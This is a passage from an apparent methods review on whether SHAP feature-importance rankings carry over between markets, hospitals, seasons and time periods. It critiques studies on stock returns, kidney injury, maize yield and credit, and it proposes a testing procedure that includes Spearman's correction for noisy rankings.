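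They attribute the difference largely to individual investors, who account for more than 80% of trading in China and often speculate over short periods. Some of their other results support this. For small companies, whose shares individual investors tend to prefer, their neural network relied more on volatility and momentum and less on fundamentals. When it predicted returns over a year instead of a month, liquidity and momentum became less important.

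Still, the choice of model explains some of the gap. The Chinese ranking averages over all the methods, and the ranking from the neural networks alone puts momentum and volatility above fundamentals, which is closer to the US pattern. *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demirbaga and Xu, 2024) reports a similar split within the US market. XGBoost and a decision tree relied mostly on past prices, while a neural network and a nearest-neighbor model relied on fundamentals. These results need caution because XGBoost reportedly explained 76% of the variation in monthly returns on new data, compared with a best figure of 0.4% in the US study that Leippold and colleagues cite.

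Choi, Jiang and Zhang (2023) make a cleaner comparison in *Alpha Go Everywhere*, using the same 36 characteristics and the same methods in 32 stock markets. They measured importance by how steeply a neural network's forecast changes with each feature. Company size and the previous month's return were important in many markets, but the variability of trading volume and turnover was important in Japan and China and not in most others. *Machine Learning Goes Global*, which covers 46 markets, also traces most predictability to a few familiar features: momentum, reversal, value and size.

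Choi and colleagues also tested whether the differences between markets mattered for prediction. They trained one set of networks on US data and another on each local market, using data from the same years. They judged the forecasts by the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's return divided by its volatility. For equally weighted portfolios, the local networks' ratios were on average about 0.7 higher than those of the US-trained networks, even though most local markets had far fewer stocks to train on.

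The gains were larger where the local and US networks processed the same data less similarly. For the deepest networks, with larger companies given more weight, the average gain was 0.83 in the less similar half of the markets and 0.21 in the rest. If noisy training alone explained the differences between the networks, the local ones should have predicted worse, but they predicted better. This is some of the best evidence here for a real relation shift between markets.

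Much of what the networks learned in the US still transferred abroad, although local training helped. In an earlier test using the full US history, the best network for each market averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.94 before trading costs.

The results for tree models are less encouraging. The best tree model had a higher Sharpe ratio than the best linear model in 81% of cases in the larger half of the markets, but in only 38% in the smaller half. Choi and colleagues suspect overfitting. SHAP rankings can be computed just as precisely for an overfitted model, but they will partly reflect noise in the training data. An auditor who compares a large market with a small one may therefore find a difference in rankings that would shrink if the small market had a longer history.

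### Changes within one market

Even a single market can become a different domain over time. Leippold and colleagues found that the importance of several features changed abruptly around 2015, when Chinese share prices soared and then crashed. The change was clearest for the Lasso and random forests. Feature rankings varied more for neural networks than for the other methods throughout the period. The researchers attribute this to the networks' flexibility, though variation from retraining could also explain some of it.

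Property investments show a similar pattern. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes a study that used XGBoost and SHAP to predict the returns and volatility of real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pay most of their income to shareholders. The importance of the main variables changed across the global financial crisis, the low-interest years that followed, and the COVID-19 pandemic. A ranking averaged over all three periods might not describe any of them well.

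## Comparisons across hospitals and patient groups

Hospital records are less uniform than those of a cryptocurrency exchange, where an order to buy Bitcoin looks much like an order to buy Litecoin. Two hospitals may give similar patients the same drug but record it under different codes, so a feature that matters a lot in one hospital's model may not exist in the other's data.

### One kidney model, six health systems

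*Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports an early large test of how well a model and its important features carry over from one site to another. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects 10% to 15% of hospital patients. Doctors diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The researchers wanted to predict the injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records from six health systems in the central United States that store their data in a common format.

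The source data were 153,821 hospital stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center from 2010 to 2018. The researchers trained boosted trees on the earlier stays and kept the 27,603 stays from 2017 onward for testing. The model predicts kidney injury on each day of a stay, using everything recorded so far. On the test stays, its AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) was 0.76 for any kidney injury and 0.81 for moderate or severe injury.

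At each of the other five systems, the researchers compared the unchanged Kansas model (the transported model) with one trained on local data using the same method (the refitted model). The transported model's AUC for moderate or severe injury ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, so at the best site it did about as well as in Kansas. At the smallest site, with 19,542 stays, its AUC for any injury was 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the refitted model.

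The gap of 0.12 includes the effect of mismatched records as well as any difference in the patients or their disease, so it doesn't prove that kidney injury has different causes at the two sites. The Kansas data contained 38,920 variables, of which only 1,933 were present in all six systems. A refitted model could use local variables that the Kansas model was not trained on, and some of the variables the Kansas model used were missing at the other site.

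### Features that mattered everywhere, and features that mattered once

Because each system had its own model, the researchers could also make a refit comparison of the features. They took the 100 most important features from each of the six models and counted how many lists each feature appeared in. They ranked features by gain, the total improvement a model gets from splitting on a feature, and used SHAP only to plot the effects of individual features. This is therefore not a comparison of SHAP rankings, although it has the same problems.

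Creatinine, height, body mass index, age, hemoglobin and a measure of blood clotting were important at all six sites. Blood pressure, bilirubin and several blood salts were important at nearly all of them. Many other features, especially drugs and laboratory tests, were important at only one or two sites.

The most striking of these was vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Cumulative exposure to it was the second most important feature in the Kansas model and multiplied the odds of moderate or severe kidney injury by about 1.8. None of the other five sites had this feature. Their doctors also prescribed vancomycin, but their records described it at a different level of detail, for example as a general ingredient instead of a specific product. Only the way Kansas recorded the drug produced a signal strong enough for a model to detect.

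An auditor who compared the lists by name would conclude that vancomycin matters only in Kansas. The difference between the lists is a measurement shift. Two of the sites had blood vancomycin level among their important features. Laboratories normally run that test only on patients who are taking the drug, so it may have carried much of the same information.

Glucose had a similar problem. Blood-strip and serum tests have separate codes, and each was important at only one or two sites. Merging the codes for each drug or substance before training would remove some of these false differences, but not those caused by retraining variation. The study doesn't measure that variation, so we can't tell how many of the features that were important at only one site reflect a real difference between sites.

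### Predicting the loss of accuracy

A hospital considering a model developed elsewhere would like to know how much accuracy the model will lose there, without first collecting years of outcome data. Song and colleagues proposed estimating this loss from the features alone, using a measure they call the adjusted maximum mean discrepancy.

For each feature, the unadjusted measure compares the values at the source and target hospitals:

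MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are the feature's values for two random patients at the source, y and y′ are its values for two random patients at the target, and k is a similarity score that is highest when two values are equal. If the feature has the same distribution at both hospitals, patients from different hospitals are on average as similar as patients from the same one, and the result is zero. The result grows as the distributions differ more.

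The adjustment fills in features missing at the target hospital with values that would be very unusual at the source, so a missing feature counts as a large discrepancy. The researchers also weighted each feature by its gain in the source model, so a shift in a minor feature counts for little. When they added features in order of importance, the measure rose sharply at the second, vancomycin, and fell at the third, body mass index, which all the sites recorded similarly.

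With only the top feature, the measure had a correlation of 0.15 with the loss in AUC. With the top 13 features the correlation was 0.95, and with many more it settled at about 0.91. The fitted line for moderate or severe injury was

loss in AUC = −0.018 + 0.344 × discrepancy

so a hospital with a discrepancy of 0.3 should expect to lose about 0.085, taking the Kansas model from 0.81 to about 0.72.

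Each of these correlations rests on five target hospitals, and the researchers chose 13 features because that number gave the best fit. The general pattern is more convincing than the 0.95. When they repeated the exercise with each of the six systems as the source and with three kinds of model, 16 of the 18 combinations reached a correlation above 0.9. The slope is much less certain. Their combined estimate was 0.257, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.44, so an extra 0.1 of discrepancy could lower AUC by anywhere from 0.008 to 0.044.

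The measure uses no outcomes, so it can't detect a relation shift directly. It still predicted the losses well, which suggests that differences in patients and record-keeping caused most of them. But hospitals with unusual patients may also have unusual relations between features and outcomes, and six hospitals are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

### A preterm-birth model in San Francisco

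Abraham, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Dense phenotyping from electronic health records enables machine learning-based prediction*, reported much better transfer. They trained boosted trees to predict preterm birth (before 37 weeks) from billing codes recorded before week 28 of pregnancy. They trained the model on 16,857 women at Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee, then applied it to 4,215 other women at Vanderbilt and 5,978 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

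The UCSF women were about nine years older on average than the Vanderbilt women, a much larger share were Asian, and 6% gave birth early, compared with 13% at Vanderbilt. Even so, the features' mean absolute SHAP values at the two hospitals had a correlation of 0.93, and ten of the top 15 features were the same, including fetal abnormalities, a previous preterm birth, and codes for the supervision of a high-risk pregnancy.

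This is a fixed-model comparison, since the researchers never trained a model at UCSF. They suggest that the model's learned weights are "generalizable across cohorts", but the SHAP comparison can't show this because the weights were the same for both groups. The correlation shows only that the model relied on similar codes when it scored the two groups of women. A model trained at UCSF might have ranked the codes quite differently.

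Since the weights can't explain why five features dropped out of the top 15, the cause must be the patients, the way doctors use the codes, or the SHAP estimates. Sharing ten of 15 features gives a top-15 Jaccard overlap of 0.5, which suggests weaker agreement than the reported correlation of 0.93. The paper calls the 0.93 a Spearman correlation in one place and a Pearson correlation in another, so it's unclear what it measures. If it is Spearman, the many unimportant codes may have raised it, as in the freight study. A Pearson correlation would depend mostly on the few largest importances.

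The model's higher AUC at UCSF, 0.80 against 0.72, is the better evidence for transfer. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to the lower rate of preterm birth, but that can't be the whole reason. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random preterm birth above a random other birth, so a lower rate doesn't change it by itself.

Differences in labeling may be part of the explanation. At Vanderbilt, the researchers labeled births using both billing codes and recorded gestational age. At UCSF, they counted a birth as full-term if the record had a code that, in the standard coding system, applies only to uncomplicated deliveries. The UCSF comparison group may therefore have left out many women with complications, which would make the remaining women easier to tell apart from those who gave birth early.

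### Two external tests from 2026

Medical researchers now often compute SHAP values on patients from another hospital and present a similar ranking as evidence that the model generalizes. Shabaan, Kassem and colleagues (2026) took this approach for chronic jaw muscle pain in *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*. They pooled data from 1,181 patients in Egypt who had received one of six kinds of injection. They counted treatment as successful if, after three months, a patient had less pain, had a better quality of life, and could open their mouth at least 5 mm wider. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on 438 patients from one hospital, then tested both on 55 others from that hospital and 639 from elsewhere.

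In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), the outcome is whether doctors decide to send a patient for angiography after a CT scan of the heart's arteries. In angiography, a doctor threads a tube into the arteries to examine them. The researchers trained boosted trees on 8,823 patients in Calgary to predict who would have the procedure within 90 days, and applied the model unchanged to 10,596 patients in Edmonton. They reduced the model from 156 features to 15 and computed SHAP values for the smaller version.

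Both of these are fixed-model comparisons, like the preterm-birth study.

| Model | Agreement between rankings | AUC where trained | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | Correlation 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Jaw pain, random forest | Rank correlation 0.997 | 0.914 | 0.771 |
| Jaw pain, boosted trees | Rank correlation 0.993 | 0.888 | 0.787 |
| Angiography, 15 features | Same top three | 0.698 | 0.687 |

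The jaw-pain models' rankings matched almost perfectly, but these models lost the most accuracy. The random forest identified 92% of the successful treatments at the first hospital and 55% elsewhere. Chance may account for some of the drop, because with only 55 test patients, the AUC at the first hospital could plausibly lie between 0.84 and 0.99. Overfitting probably also contributed, since the AUC on the training data was 0.986.

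Another likely cause is the mix of treatments. Platelet-rich fibrin, an injection made from the patient's own blood, worked for 68% of the 151 patients who received it, but only 14 of those patients were at the hospital that supplied the training data. The models therefore had few examples from which to learn that this treatment tends to succeed, which may be why they missed so many successes elsewhere.

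If so, the problem partly explains why the ranking is stable. A feature that a model has hardly learned to use will have low SHAP importance wherever we apply the model, however much it matters for the new patients. Shabaan and colleagues take the consistent rankings as a sign that they have found "genuine determinants of treatment response", but a model trained on the other 639 patients might well have ranked platelet-rich fibrin near the top.

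In the same study, the feature rankings of the random forest and the boosted trees, explained on the same patients, had a rank correlation of 0.931 at the first hospital and 0.913 elsewhere. Changing the type of model altered the ranking more than changing the hospitals did. We would expect this if most of the variation between rankings comes from training, which a comparison using a fixed model leaves out.

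Chunta and colleagues ranked their features by both gain and SHAP. In Calgary, both methods ranked the same five features highest, but in the middle ranks, SHAP placed yes-or-no features higher than gain did and continuous features lower. The kidney study might therefore have ranked diagnosis and procedure codes higher if it had used SHAP. Its list of features that mattered at every site would probably have changed less, because most of those features ranked near the top.

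### A refit comparison within one dataset

Refit comparisons are rarer in medicine, perhaps because the second hospital often has too few patients to train a good model. Guillén and Frias-Martinez (2026), in *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease*, trained separate models for different tasks rather than different hospitals. One set classified a patient's present condition as normal, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's disease, and the other predicted the patient's condition four years after a first visit. All the data came from the same network of American research centers.

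Rank correlations between the diagnostic and prognostic models ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, and the features' effects always had the same sign in both. Tests of memory, judgment and everyday skills ranked highest in both. That is reassuring but not very surprising, because doctors use the same kinds of assessment to diagnose the disease.

The lowest of these correlations is well below those in the fixed-model studies, even though the patients came from the same source. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. The diagnostic models were trained on about 187,000 records and the prognostic models on about 4,700, so chance would have affected the prognostic rankings much more. An auditor shouldn't conclude that an explanation with a correlation of 0.61 between two trained models is worse than one with a correlation of 0.997 for a single model, because rankings from a single fixed model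 have far less opportunity to differ.

### A rank correlation over two features

The number of features matters too. In their study of a gene-silencing tool, Shoeibi and colleagues compared SHAP rankings of only two features. They describe the rank correlation as "high" across two human cell lines and "moderate" between day 2 and day 7, and they take this as further evidence that their models transfer between cell lines but not over time.

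With two features and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed, so a single comparison can't come out as moderate. Two unrelated rankings of two features agree perfectly half the time, so a "high" result is little evidence that the rankings are related. Perfect agreement meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance in a one-sided test only when there are at least four features. With four, it happens by chance once in 24 times.

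The choice of features adds to the problem because they were the absolute and ranked versions of the same gene activity. Both had the same rank correlation with the outcome, −0.468 in one cell line on day 2. A decision tree can make essentially the same splits with either, so chance during training may determine which one ranks first.

A check on the labels also weakens the conclusion about cell lines. The researchers recomputed the outcome so that no transcript used in testing had contributed to its own label. The linear model's rank correlation with the outcome then fell from 0.40 to −0.21 when the model moved between cell lines, though it was still positive within a single cell line, at 0.21. This failure could not be seen from the order of the two features, which had been stable.

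### Which kind of shift?

The three kinds of shift affect a ranking in different ways, so it helps to specify which kind occurred. Medical studies often attribute any change between hospitals to "different populations" without making this distinction.

Input shifts are the easiest to find. Patients over 65 accounted for 60% of stays at one of the kidney study's sites, compared with 36% in Kansas. In the angiography study, 10.2% of the Calgary patients took nitrates, a treatment for chest pain, compared with 6.1% in Edmonton. If a share p of patients take a drug and the model adds a fixed amount to their scores, the drug's importance is proportional to 2p(1 − p), assuming the background data come from the same city as the patients. Nitrates would then be 37% less important in Edmonton, even though the model is the same. They still ranked second in both cities, so their lead over the third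 feature must have been larger than any drop in their importance.

A measurement shift can have a much larger effect. If we apply the Kansas kidney model to a hospital that lacks its vancomycin code, every patient there appears never to have taken the drug. With local background data, vancomycin drops from second place in the ranking to an importance of exactly zero. Such a drop is worth investigating, because a common drug is more likely to have a different code than to have stopped mattering. Missing data can cause a milder version of this problem. In the angiography study, 5.9% of all values were missing in Calgary and 10.2% in Edmonton, and Chunta and colleagues suspect this is why the 15-feature model lost some accuracy. It had fewer related features to compensate for a missing one.

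Relation shifts are harder to detect. The angiography researchers also had data from Ottawa, where only 3.0% of patients went on to have angiography, compared with 13.2% in Calgary and 12.0% in Edmonton. The Ottawa patients were similar in age and sex, and the researchers think the rate was lower mainly because of local practice, such as how readily doctors refer patients and how easy the procedure is to get. If so, similar patients would have a much lower chance of angiography in Ottawa, and the Calgary model would greatly overestimate it.

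No ranking from a fixed model can show this, and even refitting the model might not change the order of the features. If Ottawa's doctors cut the odds of referral by the same factor for every kind of patient, the average prediction would fall, but each feature could still raise or lower the log-odds by as much as before.

The hardest case to classify is in the kidney study. When Song and colleagues trained models without creatinine and a related kidney test, hemoglobin had opposite effects at two sites. Higher hemoglobin went with a higher predicted risk of moderate or severe injury at one site and a lower risk at the other. The effect was not significant at the remaining four sites.

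The researchers propose that the reversal occurred because patients with moderate or severe injury had systematically different hemoglobin levels at the two sites. This mostly restates the reversal, but they add that patients with mild injury had similar levels at both. If one laboratory's equipment consistently gave higher readings, the mild cases should have differed too. A relation shift therefore seems more likely than a measurement shift, perhaps because the two sites treat different types of severe kidney injury.

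Hemoglobin was also one of the six features that ranked highly at every site when the models included all the kidney tests. An auditor who checked only whether the same features appeared on every site's list would have counted hemoglobin as a success.

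## A forecast test: explanations of maize yield in later years

An auditor who explains a hospital's model today usually wants to rely on that explanation next year, but the data to check it don't exist yet. She can use past data to test how well explanations last, by comparing one built only from earlier years with one built from the year that followed. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) ran this test on field trials of maize in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*. Their explanation of average yield held up fairly well from one period to the next, but their explanation of how yield depends on the plants' genes usually didn't, even though it was stable within each period.

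### Two targets

The data come from Genomes to Fields, a project that grows maize hybrids at many sites in North America. They cover about 270 environments, each of which is one location in one year. Sixteen features, which the researchers call concepts, describe conditions in each one, such as heat during flowering, dryness of the air and water in the soil.

The coarser target is the average yield of all the hybrids in an environment, and the finer target is how yield varies there with genotype (a plant's genetic makeup). The researchers took 2,425 genetic markers, found the direction along which the hybrids differ most, and scored each hybrid by its position along it. In each environment, they fitted a straight line to yield against score and used its slope as the finer target. If each extra point of score goes with 5 more bushels at a cool site and 2 fewer at a hot one, the slopes are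 5 and −2, and the explanation has to account for the difference using the 16 concepts.

### How they built each explanation

Each explanation is a list of 16 signed numbers, one per concept. The signs come from a linear regression of the target on the concepts, and each concept's weight is based on TreeSHAP values from an XGBoost model of the same target.

The result can differ a lot from a SHAP ranking. Suppose that both too little and too much rain reduce yield. The trees can learn this, so rain may rank high by SHAP. But a straight line through the same data could be almost flat, which would give rain a small entry in the combined list.

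The researchers compared lists using cosine similarity, which can range from −1 to 1 because the entries can be positive or negative. For two unrelated lists of 16 numbers, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a single value of 0.3 is weak evidence of agreement. The test is a refit comparison because the later year's explanation comes from that year's own data.

### Five past years and a forecast for 2024

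The researchers compared each five-year period with the year after it, from 2014–2018 with 2019 through 2018–2022 with 2023. The cosine ranged from 0.736 to 0.962 for average yield (median 0.831) and from 0.006 to 0.822 for the genotype slope (median 0.295).

Before running the 2024 test, they fixed their methods and forecast a cosine of 0.831 for average yield, with an 80% interval of 0.755 to 0.942. The measured cosine was 0.811. They made no forecast for the genotype slope because the earlier results varied too much. Its cosine in the 2024 test was 0.271.

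The researchers fixed the forecast beforehand, so they couldn't choose a flattering method afterwards. But the forecast was fairly easy to get right, because it was the median of the past results and only required 2024 to be a typical year.

They had also predicted the sign of each concept's effect on average yield, and were right about 14 of the 16. The entry for heat during flowering was negative, as expected (−0.989), but the entry for water during grain filling, which they had also expected to be negative, was +0.892. An explanation can therefore have a high overall cosine and still be badly wrong about one concept.

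### Stable within a period, but not from one to the next

The low agreement for the genotype slope might just be due to noisy explanations. To check, the researchers repeatedly resampled the data from a single period, rebuilt the explanation each time, and compared the results.

| Later year | Cosine between explanations of the same period | Cosine between earlier years and the later year |
|---|---|---|
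| 2020 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.18 |

This is the study's most important result. An auditor who saw only the middle column would judge the explanation dependable and be wrong about the following year every time.

To check how precisely they had measured the slopes, the researchers also divided the hybrids in each environment into two random halves, estimated a slope from each half, and correlated the two sets of slopes. In 2019 this correlation was only 0.352, yet the explanation agreed well with earlier years (0.822). In 2020 the correlation was 0.798 but the agreement was almost zero, so precise measurement wasn't enough to make the explanation last.

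However, neither check fully rules out noise. A single year has few environments (22 in 2024), and with only 22, a concept whose true correlation with the target is 0.3 will show the wrong sign about 9% of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether the resampling drew new environments or only new hybrids within the same ones. If the environments stayed the same, the explanations would agree partly because they all used the same 22 or so sets of weather.

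The concepts are also correlated, because hot weather is often dry. Credit could move from heat to dryness between years even if maize responded to both exactly as before. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi don't claim to know the cause. They list changes in the inputs, refitting and estimation error as possibilities, so the result doesn't prove a relation shift.

### Random splits look too good

Many researchers test a model on data set aside at random. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi split the environments this way, ignoring the year, the median cosine for the genotype slope rose from 0.295 to 0.512. For average yield it fell slightly, from 0.831 to 0.793.

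A random split puts environments from the same summer on both sides, which likely explains some of the rise. It can't explain most of it, because the cosine was still about 0.45 when the researchers held out a whole year and compared it with both earlier and later years. Having data from both before and after the held-out year probably helps too, but forecasters have no later data. The researchers acknowledge that the three kinds of split don't measure exactly the same thing, but an auditor who wants to know about next year should not shuffle the years together.

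### Grain moisture and a linear model

Detailed explanations don't always fail. When the researchers repeated the analysis for grain moisture, the median cosine was 0.907 for average moisture and 0.859 for its genotype slope. They had chosen moisture for its complete data before looking at its results.

The moisture slopes were also measured more reliably than the yield slopes. Reliability may matter more than the comparison of 2019 with 2020 suggests, but two traits are too few to tell.

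The gap for yield also persisted when the researchers used the coefficients of a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients, as the explanation. The median cosines were 0.588 for average yield and 0.227 for the genotype slope. This check is only partly independent because the original explanations already took their signs from a linear regression. The choice of method also matters a lot, since average yield looks far less predictable with ridge coefficients (0.588) than with the original explanations (0.831).

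Changing the XGBoost seed made little difference, though it affected only the weights. With all five seeds, average yield had the higher cosine in every year except 2019, when the genotype slope did.

### A high cosine with a weak ranking

After the 2024 test, the researchers compared the same explanations using several other measures.

| Measure, 2024 | Average yield | Genotype slope |
|---|---|---|
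| Cosine (main result) | 0.811 | 0.271 |
| Cosine without the SHAP weights | 0.789 | 0.145 |
| Rank correlation of absolute importance | 0.388 | −0.697 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.429 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, weighted by SHAP | 0.831 | 0.549 |

All five favor average yield, but they differ widely on how well its explanation lasted. With 16 features, a rank correlation must reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so 0.388 could easily be due to chance. The two top-five lists shared three concepts.

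Matching signs explain much of the difference. Two lists of 16 numbers with the same signs will have a cosine of about 0.75 even if their sizes are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.811 is therefore good evidence that most of the important effects kept their direction, but not that the concepts kept their order.

For the genotype slope, the concepts that mattered most in 2019–2023 tended to matter least in 2024, although a cosine of 0.271 would not suggest such a reversal.

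The study supports a claim like "heat at flowering will probably still reduce average yield next year" much better than one like "heat will still rank above dryness." Even the first claim rests on one collection of maize trials and six later years. Those six tests overlap, because each five-year period shares four years with the next.

### Fixed and retrained models over time

Other studies have tracked SHAP values over time without forecasting how well they would agree. Their results depend heavily on whether the researchers retrained the model.

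The most direct comparison is in Wu's (2026) *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, which used 24 months of synthetic card payments. Wu trained one XGBoost model on only the first three months and retrained another each month on all the data so far. Wu measured agreement with the first month's feature ranking using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Over 21 months, the lowest value was 0.97 for the fixed model and 0.71 for the retrained one. A value of 0.71 means that about one pair in seven had changed order.

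Some of that difference may come from the growing amount of training data, and Wu reports no baseline for retraining on the same months. The rankings also changed more for fraudulent payments than for all payments. For the fixed model, the lowest value among frauds was 0.82, so a stable overall ranking can hide changes in the ranking for the cases that investigators review.

Feature rankings were similarly stable on real loans when the model was fixed. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained one XGBoost model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and explained it on loans from 2017 and 2018. The rankings for those two years had a rank correlation of 0.996, although the default rate fell from 23% to 16% and borrowers' use of their credit limits changed considerably.

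A large enough shock can still change how a fixed model uses its features. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained an XGBoost model to predict which emergency patients an English hospital would admit, then tracked its SHAP values each week into the COVID-19 pandemic. Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important, and the recorded complaint became less important. The model's AUC fell only from 0.856 to 0.826, with no clear drop in the first weeks.

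Both the patients and the record-keeping had changed. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, so whether someone arrived by ambulance or on foot distinguished patients differently. Staff recorded vital signs more often. The records system also had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult." An auditor who saw only the new feature importances couldn't have told the changes in patients from the changes in record-keeping.

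The choice of agreement measure matters as much for retrained credit models as it did for maize. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained XGBoost every year on simulated loans from 2015 to 2024. The cosine similarity between consecutive years never fell below 0.991, but Kendall's correlation fell as low as 0.758, which means about 12% of feature pairs changed order.

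*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) used real credit records from around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and found larger changes below the top of the ranking. It combined boosted trees with a neural network and trained each model on a single quarter. Total debt ranked first in every model, but the time since a borrower's last late payment of 30 to 180 days ranked second in the model from early 2004 and 34th in the one from early 2008.

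The study also explained two of its models' predictions for the same borrowers, from one quarter in early 2011. Installment loans ranked second in the model trained on 2009 data and 13th in the one trained on 2011 data. Because the borrowers were the same, most of the difference must come from the models. The crisis may have changed what predicts default, but the study doesn't measure how much two models trained on the same quarter would differ.

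That missing baseline matters most when a model predicts poorly. In *Temporal Graph Learning for Forecasting Invoice-Network Liquidity Exposure*, Madugula, Esteva de la Rosa and Shankar (2026) refitted XGBoost each year to forecast companies' new invoices and compared the SHAP rankings across years. But each model was trained on at most 5,000 rows, and on the study's main measure of error the refitted models did worse overall than always predicting zero. Any differences between their yearly rankings may simply reflect how little the models learned.

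Noise can also build up over repeated updates. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on simulated data with strongly correlated features, adding 5% noise in each round. The rank correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. They attribute the recovery to the noise leveling off, but leveling off would explain a plateau better than a rise, so part of the movement is probably chance. A bank that compares this year's ranking with one from many updates ago could see a similar decline even if its borrowers' behavior hasn't changed.

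## How to test whether a ranking transfers

Suppose our auditor has one SHAP ranking for Bitcoin and another for Litecoin, and their rank correlation is 0.60. The rankings from two Bitcoin models might correlate no more strongly, so 0.60 is little evidence of transfer on its own. A reasonable test has seven steps.

1. Fix the features, their units and any groups of related features before looking at a ranking.
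2. Train several models in each domain, changing both the random seed and the training cases.
3. Measure how well the rankings agree within each domain.
4. Measure how well they agree between the domains, using the same measures.
5. Explain a fixed model on both domains, as well as comparing the refitted models.
6. Set aside a later period, and repeat the comparison on it at the end.
7. Compare the order, sign, shape and size of the effects separately.

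An auditor should define the features before comparing rankings, so that she isn't tempted to adjust them until the rankings agree. If hospitals record one drug under different codes, as in the kidney study, she should merge the codes before she knows which merges raise the correlation between rankings. She should also train on the same number of cases in each domain, since models trained on fewer cases have noisier rankings.

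Models for different domains should use different random seeds. If a Bitcoin model and a Litecoin model share a seed, XGBoost may leave the same features out of the same trees in both, which would make their rankings agree for a reason unrelated to the markets. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found a similar problem with two scores of how hard an image is to classify. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28.

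### Correcting for noisy rankings

Suppose the auditor trains ten models in each market. The average rank correlation is 0.80 between pairs of Bitcoin models, 0.70 between pairs of Litecoin models, and 0.60 between a Bitcoin model and a Litecoin model. If the markets differed only by chance, we'd expect the last figure to be about √(0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.75. The gap to explain is the 0.15 between 0.60 and this expected value, rather than the 0.40 between 0.60 and a perfect correlation of 1.

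Charles Spearman published a correction based on this idea in 1904:

corrected correlation = between-domain correlation / √(agreement in A × agreement in B)

Dividing the correlation between the two markets' rankings by the within-domain correlation gives 0.60 / 0.75, or about 0.80. This estimates how well the rankings would agree without noise. The formula treats each measured importance as a stable value plus noise, so the within-domain correlation, called the reliability, is the share of the variance that comes from the stable values. Independent noise in the two domains adds variance to both lists but no covariance between them, so it lowers their correlation.

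The reliabilities have to match what the auditor compared. If she averages the importances of ten models in each market, the between-market correlation should rise to about 0.78. The reliabilities also rise, to 0.98 and 0.96, by the standard formula 10r/(1 + 9r). With these reliabilities, the corrected correlation is still 0.80. If she divided 0.78 by the old 0.75, she would get 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation.

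Impossible values also occur by chance when the reliabilities are low. Li and Ni corrected the correlation between their two difficulty scores in each of 100 image classes. The result exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They proved that, under mild conditions, the corrected value has an infinite mean squared error even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

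They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the correction. If the upper ends were 0.90 and 0.85 in our example, the corrected value would be 0.69 instead of 0.80. This rule more than halved the error in a simulation with 500 items, but a ranking of 20 features provides much less data. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) provides software that computes the uncertainty of a corrected correlation.

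The correction is only a rough guide for rankings, even when the reliabilities are high. It assumes that each feature's noise averages to zero, but noise can only lower the rank of the top feature and only raise the rank of the bottom one. Noise also changes ranks more easily where importances are close together. *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) shows that the bias in a rank correlation depends on the shape of the underlying distribution as well as the amount of noise. The paper's correction works well in samples of 1,000, but few tabular models have that many features.

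*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Spearman's formula to rank correlations and reports the observed correlations and reliabilities beside the corrected values. Our auditor should do the same, because a reader who sees only "0.80" can't tell how much of it comes from the correction.

Reliability estimates may be too high if they come from resampling the same data. Two random samples that each contain 80% of a dataset share most of their cases, so models trained on them agree more than models trained on fresh data would. Training on separate time periods avoids this overlap but leaves fewer cases for each model.

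To check whether a gap of 0.15 could be due to chance, she can pool the data from both markets, split it at random into two artificial markets, and compare them in the same way, repeating the split and comparison many times. She should reassign whole weeks rather than single seconds, because neighboring seconds are alike. If the artificial markets rarely show such a large gap, the real markets probably differ.

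### Separating the inputs from the models

An auditor can't tell from a gap between refitted models what differs between the markets. They can narrow down the possibilities by changing which models they explain and which cases they explain them on.

| Models | Cases explained | What a difference in ranking can come from |
|---|---|---|
| One Bitcoin model | Bitcoin, then Litecoin | The inputs and how exchanges record them |
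| Bitcoin models and Litecoin models | Each model's own market | The inputs, what the models learned, and retraining |
| Bitcoin models and Litecoin models | The same mixture of both markets | What the models learned, and retraining |

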